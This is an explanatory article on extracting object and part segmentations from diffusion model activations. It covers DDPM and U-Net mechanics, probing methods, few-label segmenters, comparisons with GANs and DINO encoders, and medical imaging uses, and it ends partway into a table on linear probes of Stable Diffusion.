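# Object and Part Segmentations in Diffusion Model Features: Reading Them Out, Labelling Units, and Comparing with GANs

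## Background: diffusion models, GAN generators, and three claims about their features

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by removing noise. Its developers add random noise to each image in a large collection and train the network to estimate that noise. After training, the network can start from pure random noise and turn it, step by step, into a new image. Stable Diffusion, an open-source system that produces an image from a written description, works this way.

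That training uses no labels for objects or their boundaries. Researchers can still turn the intermediate numbers a diffusion model computes into segmentations, which assign each pixel to an object such as a bed or window, or to a part such as a headboard. Researchers had earlier found similar maps in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, where single components are sometimes active where one kind of object appears. It is hard to establish whether diffusion models are like that too, partly because "the model contains a map of the bed" can mean at least three things.

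### Adding noise and taking it away

Much later work follows the recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Let x_0 be a clean image, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let t be a step number from 1 to 1000. The noisy version at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is an array of the same size as the image, filled with independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number ᾱ_t sets the mixture. It is the product of the factors (1 − β_s) for all steps s up to t, and the β_s are small constants that rise in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02.

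With these settings, the image has a weight of about 0.985 at t = 50 and the noise a weight of 0.17. At t = 250 the two weights are nearly equal (0.72 and 0.69). The image's weight drops to 0.28 by t = 500 and to 0.006 at t = 1000, where almost nothing of the picture remains. The step number, or timestep, therefore indicates the noise level. Low timesteps mean little noise, though some papers number the steps in reverse, starting from the noisiest.

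Training is simple because the formula gives x_t directly for any t. The training program draws an image, a random timestep t and random noise ε, and combines them into x_t. The network takes x_t and t and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t). The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². Generation starts from pure noise at t = 1000. At each step, the network estimates the noise using the same weights, and the sampler subtracts a scaled share of that estimate, adds a little fresh noise, and moves to the next lower t.

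The formula is also useful for studying an existing photograph. Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, add noise to a real image up to a chosen timestep, run the network once, and keep its intermediate results. They remark that it is not obvious why a network that learns to denoise should hold any information about the meaning of a scene. One plausible reason is that a single pixel in a very noisy image carries little evidence about its original value, so a good estimate of the noise has to draw on the surrounding pixels.

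### Inside the U-Net

The denoising network is usually a U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox designed to segment biomedical images (*U-Net*, 2015). Its layers output activation tensors, which are blocks of numbers with a height, a width and a number of channels. Each channel is in effect a small greyscale map of the image, bright where some pattern occurs and dark elsewhere. Bau, Zhu and colleagues call such a channel a unit in *GAN Dissection* (2018), and the term also applies to diffusion models.

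The U-Net has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder repeatedly applies convolutions (small filters that slide over the grid) and then halves the grid's height and width, while the number of channels grows. The grid is coarsest at the bottleneck, after which the decoder enlarges it level by level. At each level, a skip connection appends the encoder's activations of the same size to the decoder's own, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. For images of 256 × 256 pixels, Ho and colleagues use six levels of resolution, which takes the grid down to 8 × 8. Each level has two convolutional blocks, and every block receives a code for the timestep.

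Convolutions connect neighbouring locations only. To connect distant ones, the U-Net also contains attention layers, and text-to-image models have two kinds of them.

Cross-attention links the image to the prompt. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, write its central quantity as

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here Q holds one vector (a "query") for each image location, K holds one vector (a "key") for each token of the prompt, and d is the number of entries in each vector. A token is a word or a piece of one. The entry M_ij is the weight of token j at location i, and the softmax makes each row of M add up to 1. The layer then outputs MV, where V holds a third set of vectors, one per token, so each location receives a weighted average of the vectors in V.

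Self-attention uses the same formula, but the keys and values also come from the image, so M_ij measures how strongly location j influences the output at location i.

An attention map is a column or row of one of these matrices, reshaped into the layer's grid. For example, a layer with a 16 × 16 grid has 256 locations. If the prompt has room for 77 tokens, the cross-attention matrix is 256 × 77, and the column for "bed" gives the cross-attention map of that word. The self-attention matrix is 256 × 256, and the row for one location gives a map of the other locations it draws on. A layer computes several such matrices in parallel, one for each "head", so each word has several maps. A diffusion model that takes no prompt has only self-attention maps.

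### Working in a compressed space

Running a large U-Net on full-size images takes a lot of compute, much of it used on detail that nobody sees. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore first compress the image to a smaller array, the latent, with a separately trained autoencoder. The diffusion model adds and removes noise there, by the same formula with the latent in place of x_0, and an image decoder then converts the clean latent back into pixels. In their text-to-image model, a 256 × 256 image with three colour values per pixel becomes a 32 × 32 grid with four values per cell, which is 48 times fewer numbers.

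This limits how precisely the features can segment an image. Even the finest maps inside that U-Net have only 32 × 32 cells, each covering a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, so enlarging them to the size of the image leaves the outlines somewhat blurred.

Rombach and colleagues also replaced the plain self-attention layers with small transformer blocks, each containing self-attention, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and cross-attention in sequence. An MLP is a stack of fully connected layers, and these blocks apply it to each location separately. Each hidden neuron in the MLP therefore has one value per location, so its values form a map and it too counts as a unit.

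The survey *Attention in Diffusion Model* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that most applications now use latent diffusion models. It also covers models that replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a chain of transformer blocks. These models still have units, but they lack the U-Net's encoder, bottleneck and decoder.

### GAN generators

A GAN generator turns a vector z of random numbers into an image in one pass. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the training method. A second network, the discriminator, receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that each is real. Training improves the discriminator's ability to tell them apart and the generator's ability to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. After training, the generator can produce images without the discriminator.

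The convolutional generators discussed here start from a coarse grid and enlarge it over successive layers to the size of the image. Bau and colleagues split such a generator at a chosen layer. The first part computes an activation tensor r from z, and the second computes the image x from r. Each channel of r is called a unit.

A GAN unit has one map for each generated image, but a diffusion unit has a different one at every timestep, so any claim about what a diffusion unit tracks must specify the noise level. A diffusion model takes a noisy image as input, whereas a GAN generator takes only z. To get a GAN's activations for a given photograph, a researcher must first find a z that reproduces it.

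### Masks, overlap and probes

A segmentation mask records which pixels belong to a given object, part or material. To compare a unit with a mask, researchers enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and choose a cutoff, so that each pixel is either on or off. The result is again a mask, and two scores for the overlap of masks are in common use. With P for the predicted mask, T for the true one, and bars for area,

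IoU = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

Dice = 2|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|)

Intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice coefficient both run from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical masks. For a single pair of masks, Dice = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), so Dice is higher than IoU when the masks overlap only partly. For example, an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 0.67. Averages over many images do not convert exactly, so papers that report different scores can be compared only approximately.

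The usual summary for several classes is mean IoU (mIoU), the average of the classes' IoUs. Each class has equal weight, however few pixels it covers. If lamps cover 2% of the pixels, a segmenter that never predicts a lamp still correctly labels 98% of pixels as lamp or not lamp, but its IoU for lamps is 0.

A linear probe tests what can be read from all of a layer's activations together. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fit a classifier softmax(Wh + b) to the activations h of one layer without changing the network. The classifier has no hidden layer, so it can only form weighted sums of the activations and compare them. For segmentation, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, use the same weights W at every location of the grid and enlarge the result to image size.

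### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that a layer "represents" beds can mean three things. The weakest is that the information is present, meaning that some function of the activations, however complicated, recovers where the bed is. A stronger claim is that a linear function is enough, so the bed can be located by applying a cutoff to a weighted sum of channels. The strongest is that a single unit is enough, so one channel outlines the bed by itself.

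The presence of information in a model's features is a weak claim, because information can be present without being easy to read out. Alain and Bengio give the example of a picture of a lion printed as a long list of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain the lion, but a person could not quickly recognise it from them. Bau and colleagues point out that a GAN generator's tensor r determines the whole image, so r must contain whatever is visible there, and the open question is how r encodes it. A single layer of a diffusion U-Net may lack some of this information, because skip connections carry some information around the layer and a very noisy input may hold little of the scene.

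Information can also be present in a layer's activations without being linearly readable. Suppose exactly one of two channels is active at bed pixels, and both or neither are active everywhere else. A small MLP can learn that rule, but a weighted sum of the channels with a single cutoff can't express it. An MLP that segments beds well from a layer's activations is therefore evidence that the information is present, but doesn't show whether it is linearly readable.

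Linear readability also doesn't imply that single units match individual objects. For example, a picture might contain a bed, a window and a lamp that cover equal areas, and a layer might have three channels, with A active on the bed and the window, B on the window and the lamp, and C on the lamp and the bed.

| Region | A | B | C | A + C − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Window | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
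| Lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum A + C − B is positive on the bed and zero everywhere else, so a linear probe finds the bed without error. Individually, channels A and C each reach an IoU of only 1/2, because each covers the whole bed and an equal area of another object, the window for A and the lamp for C. Channel B misses the bed entirely, and no choice of cutoff raises the best single-channel score above 1/2. By symmetry, the same holds for the window and the lamp, so a linear probe can find all three objects perfectly even though no single channel scores above 1/2 on any of them.

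The reverse inference is safe. If one channel traces the bed, a probe can put all its weight on that channel.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a general reason for the gap. Suppose we multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and adjust the next layer's weights to undo it. The network computes what it did before, and a refitted probe can do just as well, but the individual channels now show something else. Where the architecture permits this, there is no reason to expect single channels to mean anything. An activation function that acts on each channel separately breaks this symmetry and makes concepts more likely to line up with channels, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

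Channels A, B and C are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts' directions then cannot all be independent, so activity for one concept affects the readings of others. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate this when each concept is rare, because rare concepts seldom interfere. The bedroom example does not involve superposition, since its three concepts share three channels and have independent directions. Polysemantic units can therefore arise without superposition, and a low IoU for single channels does not show whether superposition is present. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the concepts in either case by learning a large dictionary of directions to use in place of the raw channels.

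All three claims concern what an observer can read from the activations, not whether the network uses that information to produce an image. Chen and colleagues warn that a successful probe shows only correlation, and the same is true of a unit that matches a mask. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the bed in the picture changes with them.

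## Building a segmenter from diffusion activations and a few labelled images

In 2021, Baranchuk and colleagues trained a small classifier on a few dozen labelled images to outline beds and windows, using only a diffusion model's activations as input. The classifier could then outline beds and windows in new photographs, so the activations must contain information about where these objects are. Most later work on diffusion features has adopted their choice of activations. They also tested GAN features on the same datasets, which makes their paper a good starting point for comparing the two kinds of generator.

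### The procedure

Each diffusion model in the main experiments had trained on unlabelled pictures of one kind (bedrooms, cats, horses or faces) at 256 × 256 pixels. A professional annotator then labelled a few real photographs of each kind in fine detail. The number in each resulting dataset's name is its number of classes. Bedroom-28, whose classes include headboard, side rail, lamp shade and curtain rod, has 40 labelled images for training and 20 for testing. Cat-15, Horse-21 and FFHQ-34 (faces) have 30, 30 and 20 training images.

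The procedure runs as follows:

1. Add noise to a labelled photograph up to timestep 50 and run the U-Net once.
2. Keep the outputs of decoder blocks 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12. The decoder has 18 blocks, numbered from the bottleneck outwards.
3. Do the same at timesteps 150 and 250, starting each time from the clean photograph and using the same random noise ε.
4. Enlarge all the activation tensors to the size of the image and stack them. Each pixel now has 8,448 numbers, 2,816 from each timestep.
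5. Train ten small MLPs, independently of one another, to predict a pixel's class from its 8,448 numbers.
6. To segment a new photograph, compute the same numbers for it and give each pixel the class that receives the most votes from the ten MLPs.

The U-Net's weights stay fixed during training. Each MLP has two hidden layers, with 128 and 32 neurons for datasets with fewer than 30 classes and 256 and 128 for the rest. Every labelled pixel is a training example, so 40 images provide about 2.6 million examples. The effective number is much smaller because neighbouring pixels are so alike.

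Doubling the width or depth of the MLPs changed the mIoU by at most 0.2 points, so their original size was apparently sufficient. Because the MLPs have hidden layers, their success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that a linear classifier could read it out.

### How depth and noise level change what can be read

Baranchuk and colleagues chose the blocks and timesteps by training a separate MLP on each decoder block at many noise levels. They trained on 20 labelled images of horses or faces and tested on 20 others. Blocks in the middle of the decoder gave the best segmentations at every noise level. Low timesteps worked much better than high ones, and features near the noisy end were almost useless.

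Object size also mattered. For the horse classes that cover the most area, scores began to rise while the input was still fairly noisy, and the deeper blocks did relatively well. The smallest classes became readable only at lower noise, and the shallower blocks did relatively well on them. This is roughly what one would expect, since each cell in a deep block's coarse grid covers many pixels, and noise hides small parts such as a nostril sooner than large ones such as the back.

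Clustering shows a similar pattern without any labels. When the researchers grouped the pixels of face images into five clusters by feature similarity, block 6 produced coarse regions and block 12 separated finer parts of the face. At t = 800 the clusters hardly matched the image. With the noise schedule described earlier, the image's weight at that timestep is only about 0.04, so little of the image remains in the input.

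The final recipe uses the same five blocks and three timesteps for every dataset. Tuning them for each dataset might have raised the scores, but it would have made the comparison with other methods less fair.

### Scores with a few dozen labels

The strongest competitor was MAE, a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing patches of images. SwAV, another method that needs no labels, learns to assign different views of the same image to the same cluster. Both were trained on the same unlabelled images as the diffusion models, and their features were fed to the same kind of MLP ensemble. The table gives mIoU in per cent, averaged over five runs with different splits of the data. The last four rows cover GANs and synthetic images.

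| Method | Bedroom-28 | FFHQ-34 | Cat-15 | Horse-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion features | 49.4 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 65.0 |
| MAE | 45.0 | 58.8 | 52.4 | 63.4 |
| SwAV | 42.4 | 56.9 | 45.1 | 54.0 |
| GAN encoder | 22.4 | 53.9 | 32.0 | 26.7 |
| GAN inversion | 13.9 | 51.7 | 21.4 | 17.7 |
| DatasetDDPM | 47.9 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 60.8 |
| DatasetGAN | 31.3 | 57.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 |

The lead over MAE is clear only for bedrooms. On faces and cats it is smaller than the spread between runs, and each test set has just 20 or 30 images. The diffusion features also scored higher than MAE on two larger tests, with 34.6 against 31.7 on 650 bedroom scenes from ADE20K and 59.9 against 57.8 on 500 celebrity portraits.

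The segmenter did worse with fewer labelled images. On Bedroom-28, its score fell from 49.4 with 40 images to 46.2 with 20 and 38.2 with 10. The score on horses fell less, from 65.0 with 30 images to 63.8 with 20 and 56.9 with 10. With 10 labelled bedrooms, the segmenter still beat every GAN method with 40, but not MAE or SwAV with 40. The researchers did not run MAE or SwAV on smaller label sets, so the experiment doesn't show whether diffusion features lose less accuracy as labels become scarce.

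They also tested segmenters trained on clean images of bedrooms and horses on images with 18 types of corruption, at several levels of severity. All the methods got worse, but diffusion features kept their lead over MAE and SwAV even under strong corruption. The published curves average over all 18 types, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead on corrupted images comes from the U-Net's training on noisy inputs.

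### The comparison with GAN features

A GAN generator can't take a photograph as input, so it is harder to get features for real images from a GAN than from a diffusion model. Baranchuk and colleagues dealt with this in three ways, using StyleGAN2, one of the best GANs of the time.

In "GAN inversion", a separately trained encoder estimates the input that would make the generator reproduce a photograph, and the researchers then read the generator's activations. This gave the lowest bedroom score in the comparison, 13.9. But the inversion often failed to reproduce the photographs of bedrooms, cats and horses. If the generator draws a different bedroom, its activations describe that bedroom rather than the one in the photograph, and a classifier that uses them will score badly even if the features are good.

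The "GAN encoder" row uses the activations of the inversion encoder, which does receive the real photograph. It scored higher than inversion on every dataset, which fits the suspicion that poor reconstructions were a major reason for inversion's low scores. However, these activations are not the generator's own features.

DatasetGAN, published by Yuxuan Zhang and colleagues in 2021, avoids inversion. An annotator labels a few images made by the GAN, for which the exact activations are available. A pixel classifier learns from those activations and then labels tens of thousands of new GAN images. An ordinary segmentation network, DeepLabV3, trains on this synthetic dataset and then segments real photographs. DatasetDDPM repeats these steps with a diffusion model in place of the GAN. It scored 16.6 points higher than DatasetGAN on bedrooms, 11.1 on cats and 15.4 on horses. More synthetic images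 would not have closed the gap, since both methods' scores levelled off at 30,000 to 50,000 images.

Part of that gap could come from the pictures and not the features. GAN images of bedrooms and cats contain more distorted objects, which are harder to label and less like the photographs in the test set. To measure this, the researchers trained their own diffusion-based segmenter on different kinds of labelled images:

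| Labelled training images | Bedroom-28 | Cat-15 | Horse-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 49.4 | 53.7 | 65.0 |
| Made by a diffusion model | 48.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
| Made by a GAN | 43.3 | 41.1 | 60.0 |

When trained on GAN-made images, the diffusion segmenter still beat DatasetGAN by 12.0 points on bedrooms, 4.6 on cats and 14.6 on horses. The researchers concluded that diffusion models' features are more semantically valuable than those of GANs.

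That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. DatasetGAN's final network learns only from thousands of GAN images before it is applied to real photographs. The diffusion segmenter was also trained on a few GAN images, but its features come from a U-Net already trained on a large collection of real photographs. Poor GAN images therefore hurt DatasetGAN more, regardless of how good its features are. A cleaner test would be to label new GAN images and compare segmentations made from the GAN's exact activations with those made from diffusion features of the same images.

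The results on faces do not fit the researchers' interpretation well. DatasetGAN scored 57.0 and DatasetDDPM 56.0, a difference about as large as the spread between runs. GANs of this generation also drew faces better than other images, and inversion worked best on faces (51.7, against 13.9 on bedrooms). So when the generator is good and its features can be reliably linked to photographs, most of the diffusion advantage disappears. Reading diffusion features directly still gave the best result on faces, 59.1, but the experiment with GAN-made training images did not include faces.

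The comparison shows that in 2021 a diffusion model was the better tool for segmenting real photographs with few labels. It doesn't show that a GAN's activations contain less information about the objects in the GAN's own images. It also doesn't test single units, since each of these classifiers combines many channels.

### Choosing among the activations

The five decoder blocks came from a search over one type of U-Net. Newer models have many more activations to choose from, because their transformer blocks compute queries, keys and other intermediate tensors that the original search did not cover. *Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts 279 candidate activations in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models.

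The researchers first viewed the activations as images and ruled out whole groups. Traces of the input noise run through the encoder, disappear in the first half of the decoder, and return in the second half as the network prepares its noise estimate. In self-attention queries and keys, nearby locations tend to look alike, so a location on a horse's neck may resemble the background next to it more than another part of the neck. The researchers dropped most of the queries and keys but kept some from the later decoder layers, where this similarity between neighbours helps suppress noise. This left 63 candidates, which they scored one at a time.

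Scores vary widely between individual tensors. On Horse-21, the best single tensor in SDXL reached an mIoU of 59.0, and one of the worst in the table reached only 27.7. In Playground v2, which has the same architecture but was trained separately, one tensor scored 49.8 on Bedroom-28, about the same as the full 2021 recipe of 8,448 numbers. A tensor still has hundreds of channels, so this isn't a result about single units either. The best choice also depends on the scene. Compared with a general selection, one tuned on horses scored 0.4 points higher on horses and 2.1 points lower on bedrooms.

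A better choice of activations moved SDXL ahead of its predecessor, Stable Diffusion 1.5. On Horse-21, SDXL's score rose from 53.0 with the conventional choice to 62.7 with the new one, while Stable Diffusion 1.5's rose from 59.4 to 60.2. A comparison of two diffusion models' features can therefore depend on which activations the researcher chooses.

Meng and colleagues needed features from three large models, together with cross-attention maps, to reach 66.3, while the older model had scored 65.0 by itself. The 1.3-point lead is only a little larger than the spread between runs (0.9 for the new result, 0.8 for the old). The researchers suggest that the old model is so hard to beat because it works on pixels instead of compressed latents and was trained only on horses. Both explanations are plausible, but the models differ in both respects, so we can't separate their effects from this comparison.

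Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck or decoder to guide the choice of blocks. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) therefore used linear probes to search over blocks and noise levels. Combining features from several blocks raised the mIoU on ADE20K by 1.8 points for one transformer and by 2.9 points for a variant whose encoder lacks residual connections, the shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Features at several scales still seem useful in crowded scenes.

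*Masked Diffusion as Self-supervised Representation Learner* (2023) changed the training instead, replacing the added noise with masking so that the network learns to restore hidden parts of the image. The resulting model scored 60.3 on FFHQ-34, against 59.4 for the ordinary diffusion model. The gain is small, but it suggests that useful features don't depend on Gaussian noise in particular.

### Features without added noise

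Adding noise to a photograph destroys some of what the features are supposed to capture, but diffusion models give poorer features when the input has almost no noise. Researchers therefore usually search for the best timestep for each task. Stracke, Baumann and colleagues (2024) found in *CleanDIFT* that the best timestep for segmentation with Stable Diffusion 2.1 was around 100, whereas earlier work on matching points between images had settled on 261. At 261, the added noise alone already explained a substantial part of the variation in the features.

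Feeding the network a clean image while setting the timestep to, say, 261 doesn't solve the problem. In their point-matching test this worked worse than a noisy image, presumably because the network never met that combination in training. CleanDIFT instead trains a copy of the U-Net to produce noise-free features. The copy receives the clean image x_0 and no timestep. The original, with its weights frozen, receives a noisy version x_t and the timestep t. At each of 11 places in the network, a small extra module called a projection head converts the copy's features into a prediction of the original's features at that timestep. Training minimises

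L = − Σ_k sim( proj_k(f_k(x_0), t), g_k(x_t, t) )

where f_k and g_k are the features of the copy and the original at place k, and sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For every image the training program draws three timesteps, spread over the whole range from little noise to nearly pure noise. One set of clean features thus has to support predictions for all noise levels. The projection heads are no longer needed afterwards. Training takes 400 steps, about 30 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor.

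On PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects, a linear probe performed better on these clean features than on ordinary diffusion features, even when the ordinary features came from their best timestep. The masks from the clean features also had fewer stray specks.

This is compatible with Baranchuk and colleagues' finding that one draw of noise is about as good as another. They compared using the same noise for every timestep and image with drawing it afresh, and the Bedroom-28 score stayed between 48.9 and 49.3. All of those runs included noise, so they don't rule out that using no noise is better still.

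### Medical scans

Medical images are especially hard to label because an expert has to trace the organs, while unlabelled scans are comparatively plentiful. Cho, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient 3D Brain Segmentation via Complementary 2D Diffusion Models with Orthogonal Views*, applied the 2021 recipe to brain scans with the same blocks, timesteps and ensemble of ten MLPs. They trained a diffusion model on slices from 1,015 unlabelled MRI volumes, then used one labelled volume to train the segmenter on 28 structures deep in the brain.

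The plain recipe reached a Dice score of 74.2%. An ordinary U-Net without pretraining, also working on two-dimensional slices, reached 62.8%, so the diffusion features helped a lot. But a three-dimensional U-Net, also without pretraining, reached 73.9% from the same labelled brain, so looking at neighbouring slices together apparently gives much of the same benefit. Training diffusion models on slices in three perpendicular directions and adding up their features raised the score to 77.3%, ahead of the best pretrained three-dimensional network at 75.4%.

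MAE scored only 23.7% here, although it came close to diffusion features in the earlier study on photographs. But that study trained only a small classifier on MAE's fixed features, while this one fine-tuned the whole network on a single labelled volume, which is difficult for a large transformer.

Because the MLPs classify each point separately, the annotator doesn't have to label a whole volume. Training on nine labelled slices, plus the easily marked background, gave 77.2% on 26 of the structures, compared with 82.4% for the complete volume. Without the background labels, the nine slices gave 65.4%.

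Abdominal CT scans were harder to segment. In *Label-efficient Multi-organ Segmentation Method with Diffusion Model*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) criticised the memory use of the 2021 method, which needs 8,448 numbers per pixel, or about 2.2 gigabytes for one 256 × 256 image at 32-bit precision. They instead kept the U-Net whole, replaced its output layer, and trained the new layers together with the decoder. The Dice score for 13 organs was 71.6% with 1% of the labelled data and 78.5% with 10%, but only 51.8% with four labelled scans.

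They also tried training only the new output layers, which worked badly. They call this strategy "linear classification", but the new layers include non-linear steps. These layers also take as input the decoder's last activations, where Meng and colleagues found that noise returns. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what the middle of the network contains.

How much the labelled set can be reduced also varies by organ. In *Unsupervised Anatomical Feature Learning via Diffusion Models* (2026), liver segmentation kept 99.4% of its performance after a cut from 35 labelled CT scans to 17 or 18, while kidney segmentation deteriorated more.

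Two other papers use the features to try to get more out of a small number of labels. *Diffusion-Driven Two-Stage Active Learning for Low-Budget Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses them to choose the few pixels an annotator labels, favouring those where predictions differ across noisy copies of the features. *DreamTeacher* (2023) trains a smaller, ordinary image network to reproduce a generator's features, so that the generator is no longer needed when the segmenter runs.

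### Where diffusion features stand in 2026

The strongest general-purpose image features now come from encoders such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, not from the methods that diffusion features were compared with in 2021. These encoders learn without labels by making their outputs for different views of an image agree. The CleanDIFT experiments showed signs of their advantage. When Stracke and colleagues used linear probes to estimate each pixel's distance from the camera, their improved diffusion features had an error of 0.444, compared with 0.344 for DINOv2.

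The pattern looks similar when labels are plentiful. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, the best combination of diffusion features in the study by Meng and colleagues scored an mIoU of 45.7, with a fairly large trained network on top. In *DINOv3* (2025), DINOv2 reached 49.5 with only a linear probe, and DINOv3 scored higher still. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the diffusion features and DINOv2 were about level at 75.9 and 75.6. The two papers used different set-ups, so only large differences between their scores are meaningful.

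The most direct recent comparison uses a single labelled image. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026), in *INSID3*, group the patches of a new image by the similarity of their features, pick the group that best matches the labelled object, and then add other groups that resemble it. Nothing is trained. They ran this procedure with five different sources of features on COCO-20i, a benchmark with 80 kinds of everyday object:

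| Source of features | mIoU |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 57.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 48.4 |
| DINOv2 | 45.1 |
| Franca | 39.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.2 |

Stable Diffusion comes last by a wide margin. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model, but they had designed the method around DINOv3 and included a correction for a quirk in its features. This may account for some of the 24-point gap between Stable Diffusion and DINOv3. The 12-point gap between Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 is harder to explain this way, since the method wasn't designed for DINOv2 either.

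Fine-tuning helps diffusion models on data similar to what they were fine-tuned on. DiffewS, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned for segmentation, scored 71.3 on the same benchmark. It scored only 34.0 on the object parts in PASCAL-Part, while the DINOv3 method, which uses no further training, scored 50.5.

The other new competitors are promptable segmenters, which have trained on huge numbers of masks and outline whatever a user points to or describes. Segment Anything (SAM) is the best known. SAM 3 was not built to carry a label from one image to another, so Cuttano and colleagues tried two workarounds. The model scored 52.9 when they pasted the two images side by side and 26.7 when they treated them as frames of a video.

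Diffusion features do better when the task is to find the outlines of things without naming them. In *Diffuse2Seg*, Hümmer, Sicking and colleagues (2026) extracted unlabelled masks from Stable Diffusion 2's self-attention and trained a small segmentation network on them. Without any human labels, the network found more of the true masks than comparable systems built on the original DINO. After further training on just 100 labelled images, it reached 93.5% of the performance of a reference model trained on 100,000. With 5,000 labelled images, it outperformed the reference model.

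Stracke and colleagues describe DINOv2 features as semantically accurate but sparse, and diffusion features as spatially dense but sometimes inaccurate about what an object is, which may explain these results. Such errors would matter most in a test like COCO-20i, which requires matching the same kind of object across different photographs, and least in drawing outlines. However, Hümmer and colleagues compared their method with systems based on the first DINO, so its advantage in outlines may not hold against the current encoder, DINOv3. None of these tests reproduces the conditions of 2021, when each diffusion model had trained on exactly the kind of picture it would have to segment.

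Image generators can also become strong segmenters through extra training. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) gave Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro some extra training in drawing segmentations as coloured pictures. The resulting model, Vision Banana, scored an mIoU of 69.9 on Cityscapes, against 65.2 for SAM 3. Neither model had trained on that dataset, and a specialist model that was trained on it scored 84.2. Vision Banana's extra training changed the network's weights and used masks that other models had drawn on web images, so its scores are better evidence of how well a generator can learn to segment than of what its activations contained beforehand.

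## Testing whether the encoding is linear

The MLPs that Baranchuk and colleagues trained show that a diffusion U-Net's activations contain information about headboards and lamp shades, but not that a weighted sum of channels is enough to extract it. Testing this requires a linear probe, and the probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

A useful comparison is between a linear probe and a nonlinear probe on the same activations. If the two score about the same, the nonlinear probe has found little that a weighted sum misses. It also helps to train the linear probe on activations from an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Activation vectors are long, and with enough channels a weighted sum can fit almost any labelling of a small training set, so some of a probe's success may not depend on what the network learned. Latent diffusion models also need a linear probe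 on their input, which comes from a trained autoencoder. If that probe already finds the objects, the denoiser may simply be passing them on.

An experiment in *Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026), a study of 3D features for laser scans, gives an idea of how well a probe can fit meaningless input. It trained linear probes on activations from two narrow levels of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with 320 channels, and on Gaussian noise of the same size. The probes on activations reached an mIoU of about 0.36 to 0.65 within 30 training steps, while the probe on noise levelled off near 0.08. Each probe was trained and tested on the same sample, so these scores show how well it can fit a scene but not whether it generalises. Noise is also an easier baseline to beat than an untrained network, whose activations still depend on the image.

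### A linear probe on Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues tested whether the self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 separate the main object in a picture from the background, and whether they encode distance from the viewer. They compared the model with an untrained network and with the autoencoder.

The researchers generated 1,000 images, each from its own prompt and starting noise, in 15 denoising steps. For labels, they used two off-the-shelf networks, TRACER to outline the most eye-catching object in each finished image and MiDaS to estimate relative depth. They discarded offensive and visibly corrupted images, images without depth (such as black-and-white comic art), and images in which TRACER found no object. Of the remaining 617 images, they used 246 for training and 371 for testing.

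Let h be the output of one self-attention layer at one denoising step, with c channels. The probe for the object mask is

d̂ = softmax( Interp( W h ) )

W contains c × 2 trainable weights, c for "object" and c for "background". Interp enlarges the two resulting maps to 512 × 512 pixels, and the softmax turns the two values at each pixel into probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and TRACER's mask. The depth probe has a single set of weights and no softmax. Each of the 16 layers has its own probes at each of the 15 steps.

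At the last step, probes on the decoder's layers reached an average Dice score of 0.85 on the test images. The best score with an untrained network of the same design was 0.30. Depth probes also did better on the trained network, with an error of 0.47 compared with 0.95 on the untrained one.

The untrained network's Dice score of 0.30 is best read as a failure to locate the object, not as a sign that the probe found roughly a third of it. If the object covers a quarter of the picture, labelling the entire picture as "object" scores 0.40. An uncertain probe can score lower than this because it will tend to predict the more common class, presumably the background, and a nearly empty mask has a Dice score close to 0.

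Activations from convolutional layers generally gave weaker results. They began to improve only where the grid had shrunk to 8 × 8 and a small filter covered much of the picture. Chen and colleagues suggest that depth depends on context from the whole image, which self-attention can supply at any grid size.

### Object masks early in denoising

Step 1 is the noisiest, and by the last step the latent is almost clean, so the autoencoder is a stronger baseline there than the untrained network. The researchers therefore also trained probes on the autoencoder's self-attention layer. A lower depth error is better.

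| | Step 5 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|
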